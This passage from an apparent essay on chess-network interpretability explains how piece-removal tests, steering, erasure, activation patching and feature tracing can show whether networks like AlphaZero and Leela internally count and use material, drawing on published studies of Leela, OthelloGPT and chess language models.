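| Pawn | −0.14 | 43% | −0.28 | 0.38 | 1 |
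| Knight | −0.48 | 26% | −1.05 | 1.15 | 3.0 |
| Queen | −0.94 | 3% | −3.48 | 3.58 | 9.4 |

This network would match the conventional weights well. Without the conversion to log-odds, the queen would have seemed worth only 5.2 pawns (0.99 divided by 0.19), close to its low value in *PAWN*. *PAWN* also ran Stockfish to a search depth of 20, so its values describe the whole engine rather than the network alone.

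The test should use many positions because the result depends on which piece we remove. *PAWN* gives the example of a White pawn on a2 that is worth less than most other pawns because removing it opens a file for the rook on a1. The test should report how much the results vary as well as their average.

Unlike the regression, this test can show whether extra material matters less when a side is already far ahead. On the logistic curve for computer games, three extra points raise the expected score from 50% to 85% when material is level, but only from 95% to 99% when the player is already five points ahead. We could add the same knight to a level position and to a winning one, and see whether the network's estimate also rises by that much less in the winning one.

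We can also test immediate tactics by removing a knight that the opponent is about to win anyway. A player wouldn't think that this costs a full knight, and neither should the network's estimate. (These pairs need their own group, since the positions aren't quiet.)

To test how the network treats trades, we have to look at the policy head. We can start with two copies of a position in which the player to move can make an even trade of knights. We add a rook where it doesn't affect the trade, giving it to that player in one copy and to the opponent in the other. If the network uses material as people do, it should usually give the trade a higher probability when the player to move has the extra rook.

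Removing a knight by hand often creates positions unlike those in human games, a problem the regression largely avoids. In a human game, a player who is a knight down often has something in return or has just lost the knight through a mistake, but usually neither is true in the test positions. Such positions may also be rare in AlphaZero's later training games, because it seldom loses a knight for nothing and in most games a side resigned once its position looked hopeless, so the value head could be less reliable on them.

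### When pieces depend on each other

Removing one piece at a time also misses how the pieces work together. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king. White can usually force checkmate with both pieces but not with either one alone, so losing either turns a win into a draw. The bishop and the knight therefore each seem to be worth 50 percentage points of expected score. These values add up to 100 points, but removing both pieces lowers White's expected score by only 50.

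Spinnato avoids this double counting with Shapley values, which average a piece's contribution over every combination of the other pieces. With only a bishop and a knight, the knight's Shapley value is

$$\phi_N = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(E_N - E_0) + (E_{BN} - E_B)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(50\% - 50\%) + (100\% - 50\%)\bigr] = 25\%$$

where $E_0$ is the expected score with just the kings and the other subscripts show which pieces White has. The bishop also gets 25 points, and the two add up to the correct total.

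But the average includes many positions very different from the one on the board, and Spinnato warns that a piece's score isn't the change we would see if we removed it. When players talk about being a knight down, they mean the current position without the knight. Removing one piece at a time is therefore closer to the human idea, as long as we don't add the results together. To test whether a network's evaluation includes a bonus for the bishop pair, for example, we could compare how far it falls when we remove one of two bishops with how far it falls when we remove a lone bishop.

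### Shared credit and hidden exceptions

A regression can't reliably estimate separate weights for quantities that usually change together. Suppose that, after scaling, material and mobility are equal in 95% of positions. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 then give identical predictions in those positions. Only the remaining 5% can distinguish between these weights, so a few unusual positions could change the result. The weight for material in the second formula is therefore less certain than material's place in the order of learning.

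The regression on piece differences has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The regression has no term for mobility, so if the value head relied on mobility, the piece weights would absorb the effect. Removing a knight doesn't solve this, because it removes the knight's moves too. We could compare removing an active knight with removing one that can hardly move. If the estimate fell by about as much in both cases, mobility would be a poor explanation.

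Players also value a trapped piece less, so the network's verdict can differ somewhat from the material balance even if it uses material as people do. In one of Spinnato's positions, a free White rook raised the winning probability by 0.56, while a hemmed-in Black rook lowered it by only 0.32. Those figures come from Stockfish, but they show how much the values of two rooks can differ.

Average piece values hide such differences. *PAWN* trained a small network to predict a piece's value in Stockfish's evaluation from its type, colour and square. On games between grandmasters, its predictions were wrong by 0.78 of Stockfish's nominal pawns on average, about half the typical drop in evaluation when a pawn was removed. A network could weight pieces perfectly on average and still score a sacrifice for a winning attack as if the player had simply lost a piece. Absolute error makes such cases especially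 easy to miss, because a few exceptions may hardly affect the fit.

Finally, neither test shows whether the network uses the count that a probe finds inside it to produce its output. A network whose value head used a separate calculation instead could get the same results in both tests. To rule this out, we have to change the count inside the network without changing the board.

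## Changing the internal count to see what follows

A network computes its layers in order, so researchers can pause it after one layer, alter some of the activations, and then run the remaining layers. The input board stays the same. If the later layers rely on the material count, altering it should change the expected result or the move probabilities.

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the activations at the chosen layer and $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$ the probe's estimate of the material balance for the player to move. Let $L(\mathbf{z})$ be the log-odds of that player's expected score, as the later layers compute it from $\mathbf{z}$. There are four main ways to find out how $L$ depends on the count.

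### A tiny push: the gradient

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the log-odds change with each activation. To get the effect of the material count, we combine it with the probe's direction:

$$s(\mathbf{z}) = \nabla L(\mathbf{z})^{\top}\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}$$

Dividing by $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{w}$ makes $s$ the change in log-odds per point of material. Concept activation vectors, first used on image classifiers, are based on the same idea. Researchers using this method compute $s$ for many inputs and report how often it is positive, compared with how often it is positive for random directions.

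In the hypothetical forecasting network, the log-odds are $u \ln(10)/4$, so $s$ is 0.58 in every position. It is −0.58 in the reversing network and 0 in both the ignoring and decisiveness networks. The decisiveness network's reaction shows up only in the gradient of the draw probability.

The gradient takes little compute, and the network only processes real positions. But the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network evaluates any lead of less than two points as a probable draw, and its evaluation rises sharply for bigger leads. In a level position the gradient would be 0, even though an extra knight would change the evaluation a lot.

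### A bigger push: steering

Steering adds the direction to the activations in an amount we choose. To raise the reading by $\delta$ points, we can use

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \delta\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}$$

If $\mathbf{w} = (2, 1)$ and $\delta = 3$, we add 1.2 to one activation and 0.6 to the other, and the reading rises by $2 \times 1.2 + 0.6 = 3$.

However, the probe's direction isn't always the right one to add. Suppose one activation equals $M + K$, where $M$ is the material balance and $K$ is a measure of king safety, and another equals $K$. The probe reads $M$ exactly with the weights $(1, -1)$. Steering by three points along these weights adds 1.5 to the first activation and subtracts 1.5 from the second, so the activations now represent a less safe king as well as more material. A real extra knight would add 3 to the first activation and leave the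 second unchanged.

We can find this better direction without knowing what each activation means. We take many pairs of positions that differ by one knight, subtract the activations without the knight from those with it, and average the differences. Calling the result $\mathbf{d}$, we steer with

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \delta\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}}$$

The probe now sets only the amount. This matters especially for sparse probes, which put all their weight on a few activations even if the network spreads the count over many.

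A chess network has separate activations for each square, so we also have to choose which squares to add the direction to. Sandmann and colleagues averaged gradients over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares into one list of 768 numbers per concept and layer, and added the same list to every square. That suits a quantity like the material balance, which doesn't belong to any one square, but only if the network stores it the same way on every square. The averaged difference $\mathbf{d}$ doesn't need this assumption, because it can have different values for different squares.

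### Taking the count out: erasure

Erasure removes the count instead of changing it. If the network uses the count, erasing it should make the network's value estimates worse, particularly in positions with unequal material.

The oldest of the three common methods, iterative null-space projection, fits a probe and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

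That probe now gives the same reading for every position, but a new probe may find the count elsewhere in the layer. So researchers fit a second probe, remove its direction too, and repeat this until new probes do no better than guessing.

Mean projection removes the direction between two average activations, one over positions where the player to move is ahead and the other over positions where that player is behind. It doesn't involve fitting a probe, and it may leave some information about the size of the lead.

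LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making sure that no weighted sum can recover the quantity. For a single number like the material balance, it amounts to

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - \frac{g(\mathbf{z}) - \bar{g}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{s}}\,\mathbf{s}$$

where $g$ is the best unpenalised probe, $\bar{g}$ is its average reading, and $\mathbf{s}$ lists the covariance of each activation with the balance. After this step every covariance is zero, so a new linear probe can only predict the average.

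We can compare the methods on a layer with two activations, $M$ and $M + K$, where $M$ and $K$ are independent and both average zero. In a position with $M = 3$ and $K = 1$, the activations are 3 and 4.

| Method | Activations afterwards | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection, one round | 0 and 4 | Some of $M$, mixed with $K$ |
| Null-space projection, two rounds | 0 and 0 | Nothing |
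| Mean projection | −0.5 and 0.5 | $K$, as the difference between them |
| LEACE | 0 and 1 | $K$ |

Null-space projection has to remove both activations to remove $M$, and this also removes king safety. If the value estimates then got worse, we couldn't tell whether removing $M$ or removing king safety was responsible.

Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations to erase dependency labels, which record the grammatical role of each word. BERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions by null-space projection, so the drop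 in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property.

The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, did much better, each removing only 41 directions to erase the dependency labels. Accuracy fell to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, compared with 94% when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 41 random directions.

The material balance is one number rather than 41 grammatical categories, so erasing it should require fewer directions and cause less damage. The bigger danger is that erasing it changes nothing even though the network uses it. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using test sentences whose answers depend on exactly two known features. In one network, erasing either feature lowered the probe's accuracy by at least 40 points, but the network's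 own accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of its original 79.8%.

Rozanova and colleagues even erased the correct answer itself, which lowered this network's score by only 1.6 points, though it lowered another network's by 16.5. They think the procedure removes too few of the network's many directions to have an effect. If erasing something doesn't change a network's output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. This also weakens Elazar and colleagues' conclusion about phrase boundaries.

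Another test is to remove everything from the activations except the directions that the probes found. In a chess network, we would keep only the material directions and check whether the value head still ranks positions by material. If it did, those directions would be enough to produce the value head's forecast. This would be a harsh test, because activations without any information about kings or pawn structure are very different from those the value head was trained on.

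### Borrowing activations: patching

Activation patching is the copying method that Huang and Chang used on their counting network. In chess, the copied values come from another real position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used activation patching on Leela with 22,500 puzzles. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it on the original again, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed version.

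The measure was the drop in the log-odds of the correct move. In early layers, the changed square mattered most, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the square where the player's *next* move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those at the most influential of the ordinary squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55. By that layer, Leela had moved important information away from the changed square.

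For material, we would use a position and a copy with one knight missing. Copying a whole layer would tell us nothing, since every later layer would then compute exactly what it computes for the copy. Copying only the square of the missing knight in an early layer isn't much better, because it just removes the knight from the board by another route. We want to transfer the count alone:

$$\mathbf{z}_A' = \mathbf{z}_A + \bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_B) - g(\mathbf{z}_A)\bigr)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}}$$

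Here $A$ is the position with the knight and $B$ is the one without it. This is steering again, but we take the amount from a real position instead of choosing it ourselves.

The donor can be an unrelated position instead of a copy of $A$. For example, the player to move could be missing three pawns, or have a rook against a bishop and five pawns. Both positions have a balance of −3. If later layers use a general count, the value should change by about the same amount with either donor.

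### The pieces are still on the board

Material is harder to test by intervention than most concepts, because skip connections carry the piece locations deep into the network and adding up the pieces is easy. If we erase the count after layer 8, layer 10 may be able to compute it again. The value estimate would then hardly change, and we might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the count. Steering has the same problem to a lesser degree, since later layers could move a false count back towards the true one.

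We can detect this by fitting separate probes to the later layers and reading them after the intervention:

- If the count reappears and the value stays the same, the test has told us nothing about use. The network has recomputed the count or had another copy.
- If the count stays erased and the value stays the same, the network probably doesn't rely on that count, though it could still add up piece values in some way that a weighted sum can't detect.
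- If the count stays erased and the value estimates get worse, the network probably uses it, provided the same amount of random erasure does less harm.

Intervening at every later layer prevents the original count from coming back. However, skip connections also carry our changes forward, so adding three points at each of ten layers could raise the final reading by 30. It is safer to work out at each layer how far the reading is from its original value plus three, and add only that difference.

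The other option is to intervene just before the output heads, where little computation remains. In AlphaZero, this is also where a sparse probe can recover the simple material difference well, according to McGrath and colleagues. But a negative result there would apply only to the last layer, because the network could have already used the count in earlier layers to compute who is winning.

Steering also makes a layer's activations inconsistent. In every training position, the count matched the pieces on the board, but after steering, the activations can represent both equal material and a three-point lead. No real position produces this combination, so the later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about normal play. A mismatch of one pawn is presumably less disruptive than a mismatch of a queen, which is a reason to trust the results of small shifts more.

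Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such interventions work. They altered whether BERT's last layer represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the target, and selectivity is how little it changed another property, in this case the grammatical number of a different noun. Both run from 0 to 1.

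| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure by null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Switching singular and plural, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Switching singular and plural, best non-linear method | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Switching the value worked far better than erasing it. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because English has sentences with plural subjects but none whose subject is neither singular nor plural. Erasure is less of a problem in chess, because level positions exist and removing the count mostly means setting it close to level. Still, their results favour shifting the material count over erasing it. They also found that linear methods were the most reliable only in the last three of BERT's twelve layers. If chess networks are similar, a linear shift in an early or middle layer may fail even where the network uses the count.

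### The full test

We can combine these methods into one test of whether the network uses the count that a probe finds.

1. **Collect matched positions.** Use quiet positions, and choose them so that the side with more material is the more mobile one in only half of them. Do the same for king safety. Keep three separate sets, for fitting, checking and testing.
2. **Fit the probe** to the first set, and compute $\mathbf{d}$ from pairs in that set that differ by one knight.
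3. **Measure the real effect** of putting back a missing knight, in the same way as in the piece-removal test.
4. **Shift the count.** Return to the board without the knight and raise the probe's reading by three points. Run the later layers and record the log-odds. Then lower the reading by three points instead.
5. **Check the shift.** Fit new probes for material, mobility, king safety and piece locations to the second set. The material reading should have moved by about three and the others hardly at all.
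6. **Repeat with other directions.** Use random directions and directions for other concepts, with a change of the same overall size.
7. **Repeat at other layers**, and watch whether later layers undo the shift.

Sandmann and colleagues compared their concepts with 50 random vectors that were equally likely to point in any direction. But a network's activations tend to vary along a limited number of directions, and most others may have little effect on later layers, so almost any direction taken from real activations could beat this baseline. A tougher control is the difference between the activations for two real positions with the same material balance, scaled to the same length as the concept vector.

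Here are some invented results:

| Change | Material reading | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Put the knight back | +3.0 | +1.15 |
| Raise the count by three | +3.0 | +0.90 |
| Lower the count by three | −3.0 | −0.95 |
| Differences between positions with equal balance | 0.0 | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| Raise mobility | +0.1 | +0.25 |

Shifting the count produces 78% of the effect of a real knight. The effect reverses when we reverse the shift, and it is much stronger than in the controls. This would be good evidence that most of a knight's effect on the forecast passes through the count. We shouldn't expect 100%, because a real knight also attacks squares and defends other pieces. If the shift had produced only a tenth of the effect, the network would have to get most of the knight's value in some other way, even if the probe read the count perfectly.

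Reversing the shift is important because damaging the network can also change its output. If raising and lowering the count both moved the estimate towards 50%, we would suspect that we had only damaged the network.

The same experiment can address each of the four marks of human use:

| Mark | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More material raises the expected result | Raising the count helps the player, and by fewer percentage points when that player is already far ahead | The effect is no bigger than for the controls, or has the wrong sign |
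| Conventional weights | Restoring a queen moves the count three times as far as a knight, and the log-odds follow | A queen and a pawn move it equally |
| Gives way to compensation and tactics | Raising the reading for an attack can offset a lower count, and a knight about to fall adds little to the estimate | A three-point deficit decides the forecast whatever else we change |
| Guides captures, trades and sacrifices | Raising the count makes even trades more probable | The value changes but the move probabilities don't, or trades become less probable |

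The test for conventional weights can be circular. If we fit the probe with a queen labelled as nine points, it may read nine points for a queen only because of that label. We can avoid this by fitting it only to positions that differ in the number of knights, with each knight labelled as three, so that the probe has no information about queens. If restoring a queen still changes the reading by about nine, the network itself must put knights and queens on a common scale. If the reading doesn't change, the probe has found a count of knights, not of material.

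Patching can also show how a network handles tactics. Suppose the opponent is about to capture a knight for nothing. The network could leave this knight out of its count, or include it and subtract its value later. People can do either, so both would fit the third mark. To tell which the network does, we take the count from a copy of the position without the knight and insert it into the original. If the network had already left the knight out, the estimate should not change. If it subtracts the value later, the estimate should fall by about a knight's value, because the network subtracts a knight that the inserted count already leaves out.

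A brief search found no study that has run this whole test on material. Sandmann and colleagues come closest, because they steered Leela along Stockfish concepts that include material. Other experiments have run parts of the test on other quantities.

### Board games with an editable board

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of Hex, compared probes and behavioural tests at 21 checkpoints but did not intervene on the network. The agent started to pass the tests before probes started to find the concepts. The full program, which includes search, also improved before the network's own move choices did. The paper's explanation is that the search discovers a concept and training then builds it into the network.

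The same could happen with material. Early in training, AlphaZero might win pieces and games through search before its network has a compact count of material, so good play with material at that stage wouldn't show that the count exists or that it affects play. This is another reason to test the network without search and at several checkpoints.

Researchers first succeeded in editing a network's internal board in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. They usually study OthelloGPT, a small transformer that receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. They can read from its activations whether each square is empty, has a disc belonging to the player to move, or has one belonging to the opponent.

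In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed one square in this internal board by adding the probe's direction at every layer. They compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, there were almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each position separately, so each edit had many chances to succeed. In the material test, the probe's scale fixes the strength in advance, so a success would be stronger evidence.

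In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, players remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Editing the network's internal board in that variant worked almost as well with a probe fitted to ordinary Othello as with one fitted to the variant. The network uses a shared internal board for both games, and a separate mechanism in its middle layers selects which rules to apply. When Chawla and colleagues steered that mechanism, the network switched rules.

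This makes the losing-chess example more realistic. A network trained on both ordinary and losing chess might well keep one material count for both games and use it in opposite ways. Steering the count would then raise the expected result in one game and lower it in the other. Chawla and colleagues also warn that adding a direction at all eight layers may be too strong an intervention, and they leave open how much the network compensates for changes to a single layer.

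### Deleting a piece from a chess network

Karvonen (2024) did the same kind of editing on chess models in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million Lichess games. The models get no board as input, but a probe on the 16-layer model identifies the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

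For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The written record still contained the piece. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

| 16-layer network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
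| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, the network often chose moves for the missing piece. The edit mostly stopped this. The lower figure for the original board partly reflects the edit's success, since the edited network sometimes moved another piece to the square it now treated as empty. But after Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the network's representation of the other pawns also became less distinct.

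These results show that a chess network can rely on its internal record of where the pieces are, but not that it uses what the pieces are worth. To stop moving a deleted queen or pawn, a network only has to represent the square as empty. These networks also have no value head, so there was no forecast of the game's outcome to compare.

Karvonen's other experiment is more like steering a material count, because it changes a single number that isn't tied to any particular square. He averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for skill. The table shows how often the 16-layer network beat Stockfish's weakest level in 5,000 games.

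| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more convincing than the big drops, because almost any damage makes a network play worse. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from the random moves that the players are weak and so predicts weak moves, and that adding skill corrects this. Researchers can thus add a direction to change a number that a network computes for itself, and this can strongly affect its play. Nobody has shown this for the material balance, but the experiment makes it plausible.

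### Tracing features without human labels

All these probes start from a human concept. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead found features first and interpreted them afterwards. They trained replacements for the components of a large Leela network. Each replacement is built from thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square. To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares where it is most active and tested a rule against them. One feature, for example, is active exactly on the squares of the player's own pawns.

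In their main example, White can give checkmate by taking on h7 with the queen, but Leela gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture. The team changed White's pawn on g2 in two ways:

| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |
| Keep the pawn, but switch off the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% |

On the log-odds scale, the internal change has 96% of the effect of the real one. The full test requires this comparison, but here it covers only one position, one pawn and the policy head. The feature is also in the network's first layer, where switching it off is close to removing the pawn from the input.

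With one pawn fewer, White is more likely to play the winning move. Lin and colleagues trace this to Leela's assessment of threats and of whether the queen is protected, not to material. Deleting a piece inside a network changes everything that depends on the piece's location, so a change in the output doesn't show that the network uses a material count. Only changing the count while leaving the piece locations alone can test that.

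They also found direct evidence of backup copies. Three features in different layers carry the information that White's bishop controls h7, which the checkmate depends on. Removing the bishop's contribution to all three lowered the move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%. An intervention twice as strong as removal lowered it to 0.7%. The small drop suggests that other features carry the same information, which could also happen when erasing a material count. The larger drop is harder to interpret, because an intervention that goes beyond removal may also disrupt other things.

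The published selection of features includes detectors for individual pieces but none for the material balance. The selection is incomplete, so Leela may still have such a feature. Two of the published features, both from one of the last layers, are closely related to the forecast. One is active mostly in positions that Leela evaluates above +0.8, and the other mostly in positions below −0.8.

These two features would be a good place to start looking for a count without assuming one exists. Lin and colleagues' method can measure how switching off one feature changes another. We could switch off the detectors for a knight, a rook and a queen in turn and trace the effects forward to the two value features. If the effects all passed through the same few features, with sizes close to 3, 5 and 9, Leela would have a material count that people could recognise. If each piece affected the forecast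 through different features, there would be no single count for a probe to find.

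## Positions where the material balance misleads

In most positions, the side with more material is also more likely to win. A network that only counts points will therefore give similar answers to a strong player, and so will a network that relies on something else, such as how active the pieces are. If a network gives a player who is a knight ahead an expected score of 85%, it could be judging the position in any of these three ways. Their answers differ only where the material balance doesn't match the likely result, so we can learn more about how a network judges positions from a few of these than from thousands of ordinary ones.

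Here are some examples. The third column uses the logistic curve for computer games, and the last is a rough guess:

| Situation of the player to move | Balance | Expected score from the count alone | A strong player's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight ahead in a quiet position | +3 | 85% | about 85% |
| Has just lost the queen, but can take the opponent's queen in return | −9 | under 1% | about 50% |
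| Has given up the exchange for much better placed pieces, as Kasparov did | −2 | 24% | about 50% |
| A knight ahead, but can't stop checkmate | +3 | 85% | 0% |

The queen trade and the checkmate test whether a network accounts for immediate tactics, and Kasparov's sacrifice tests whether it accounts for compensation. Both abilities belong to the third mark of human use. A network that evaluates positions only by piece activity would do well on Kasparov's sacrifice, so a good test also needs positions where the side with more active pieces is a rook down and losing.

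### Captures in progress

Stockfish 8's handcrafted score doesn't look ahead, so it is badly wrong in the middle of a queen trade. This does little harm, because Stockfish's search plays out the captures before using the score. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its value head may have to evaluate a position halfway through a trade. Its estimate there will be more accurate if it accounts for the next capture.

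This difference may explain the 12 large probe errors mentioned earlier, in which White could take Black's queen and the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did. The probe read the tenth layer of the fully trained network.

When Black's queen has just captured White's and White is about to recapture, Stockfish's static score still puts White a whole queen behind. A probe that rates White higher is wrong about that score but closer to the truth about the game. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion" between the two programs, and there are good reasons to prefer that explanation to noise. The errors share a very specific feature, which random errors would not. Most of the positions also lie close together when the researchers plot the layer's activations by similarity. And the researchers didn't search for a striking example. This was the first combination of concept,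 layer and checkpoint they tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff for a large error.

This evidence comes from a probe at one layer, and the value head might use the same information differently. The probe may also overstate White's advantage, for instance by adding a fixed bonus whenever White can take a queen, even if Black can then take something valuable back. We could check whether the network has already allowed for the capture by running the value head on each of the 12 positions before and after White takes the queen. If it has, its estimate should hardly change, whereas a plain material count would jump by nine points.

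### Long-term sacrifices

In a queen trade, the material count misleads for only one move, but after a long-term sacrifice it can mislead for the rest of the game. AlphaZero has a reputation for such sacrifices, largely because of its matches against Stockfish 8. Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* studies games from these matches.

The games come from the full program, so the search might have found the sacrifices without much help from the network. This is a serious problem for short combinations, because if a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate in three moves, the search can reach the checkmate and score it exactly, however the value head scores the position after the sacrifice.

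Long-term sacrifices are better evidence about the value head. If the compensation lasts for twenty moves, most of the search's paths end in positions where AlphaZero is still behind in material. The search averages the value head's estimates of those positions, so it will choose the sacrifice only if many of the estimates are favourable despite the missing material. If the value head only counted points, the search would reject the sacrifice.

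A game record doesn't show which positions the search reached or how the value head rated them. Authors also tend to choose memorable games, and a sacrifice that worked against Stockfish 8 may have worked partly because Stockfish defended badly. To learn whether AlphaZero gives up material only when it gets enough in return, we would also need to see the sacrifices that failed and those its search examined but rejected.

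The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained avoids the first problem because it plays without a tree search. They report that it often gives up material for long-term gain. It rarely exposes its own king but will give up material and time to expose the opponent's. In one online game against a human, it made a correct exchange sacrifice, the same kind of trade as Kasparov's.

The network isn't always right. In another game it rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. The masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish, and after one more move the network did too.

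A network can thus favour a long-term sacrifice without searching. However, this transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which already included the results of search. AlphaZero's network might have learned something different from self-play. The description of its style is also based on selected games, without a count of good and bad sacrifices.

A more direct test would use positions where the opponent has just accepted a sound long-term sacrifice. We would run the value head alone on each position and on a copy with the sacrificed piece restored. A network that uses material as players do should rate the original as roughly level and the copy as much better for the side that made the sacrifice. If it rated both the same, it would be ignoring material instead of weighing it against the compensation.

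### Winning moves that Leela drops

Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela's network without search on thousands of Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, and the best move often gives up material.

The researchers wanted to know which move Leela would choose at each stage of its computation. They set the contributions of all layers after a given layer to zero and passed the result to the policy head, which turned it into move probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, doesn't involve training a probe, so the chess knowledge in the resulting moves must come from Leela.

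These partial networks play better when they use more layers. In a tournament between them, the version that skipped all 15 layers had a rating of 351, the one that used the first six reached 993, and the one that skipped only the last reached 1670. The complete network reached 2268. In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Within a single run, early layers gave most of the probability to captures, some middle layers ranked a losing queen check first, and the final output gave the sacrifice 88%.

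In other puzzles, an earlier layer favours the winning move but the final output favours something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Four of their examples show how large the change can be:

| Winning move | Highest probability at an earlier layer | Final probability | Leela's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, with checkmate in two | 88% | 6% | Queen to c8 (37%) |
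| Queen takes on c8, leading to checkmate | 73% | 29% | Queen takes on a7 (64%) |
| Rook takes on g7, winning the queen | 83% | 32% | King to f1 (53%) |
| Rook takes on g4, winning material | 88% | 12% | Rook to f1, with check (40%) |

Sacrifices are common among the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues count a solution as a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting value at any point in the winning line. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solution was a sacrifice in 57% of the forgotten ones but only 26% of those Leela solved.

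Despite these percentages, Leela plays most of the sacrifices it finds. The final output solves 88.6% of the puzzles, and the reported figures imply that about 450 are forgotten. That makes roughly 2,300 solved sacrifices and 260 forgotten ones. Leela therefore drops about 10% of the sacrifices it finds at some layer, compared with 3% of other solutions.

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the full Lichess database. They kept only puzzles whose first move a weaker network had missed, and in which Leela gave each later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. In this set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela chose a quiet move instead. The share of sacrifices is probably higher than in the general set because the filter selects for surprising first moves.

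### Calculation, value and search

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela drops these moves because it hasn't computed what follows them. They repeated the patching experiments from the earlier study of look-ahead in Leela, and the square where the player's next move would land again had an unusually large effect on the winning move's probability.

They also cut the single attention link that carries information from that square to the square of the first move, in puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the winning move first at the second-to-last layer. With the link cut, the network no longer ranked the winning move first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when all 4,095 other links in the same part of the network were cut. At least some of the dropped solutions therefore depend on calculation. The network mostly drops solutions at the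 very end, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved just before the final step of the last layer.

Leela's value head does better than its policy head here. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Before the move, it doesn't yet recognise the win:

| Set of puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | Chance of winning after the correct move |
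|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

A high estimate after a sacrifice isn't necessarily good evidence for the third mark. Right after the queen takes on c8, for instance, White has just captured something and Black hasn't taken the queen yet, so a program that only counted material would also give a high estimate. But White could also have taken on f7 with the queen, again giving check. The value head puts White's chance of winning at 100% after the capture on c8 and at 0% after the one on f7, which Stockfish rates as more than eleven pawns in Black's favor. A count of captured material can't explain that difference. A good further test would be to read the value head one move later, when the opponent has accepted the sacrifice and the material is gone.

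The fourth mark is that a network gives up material when it gets something in return. Leela's policy head falls short in the forgotten puzzles, where it often rejects a sacrifice even though the value head rates the resulting position as winning. Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The policy would therefore have learned to play these moves if the positions had come up in training. The researchers think these positions almost never came up, and that Leela applies habits that work well in ordinary games.

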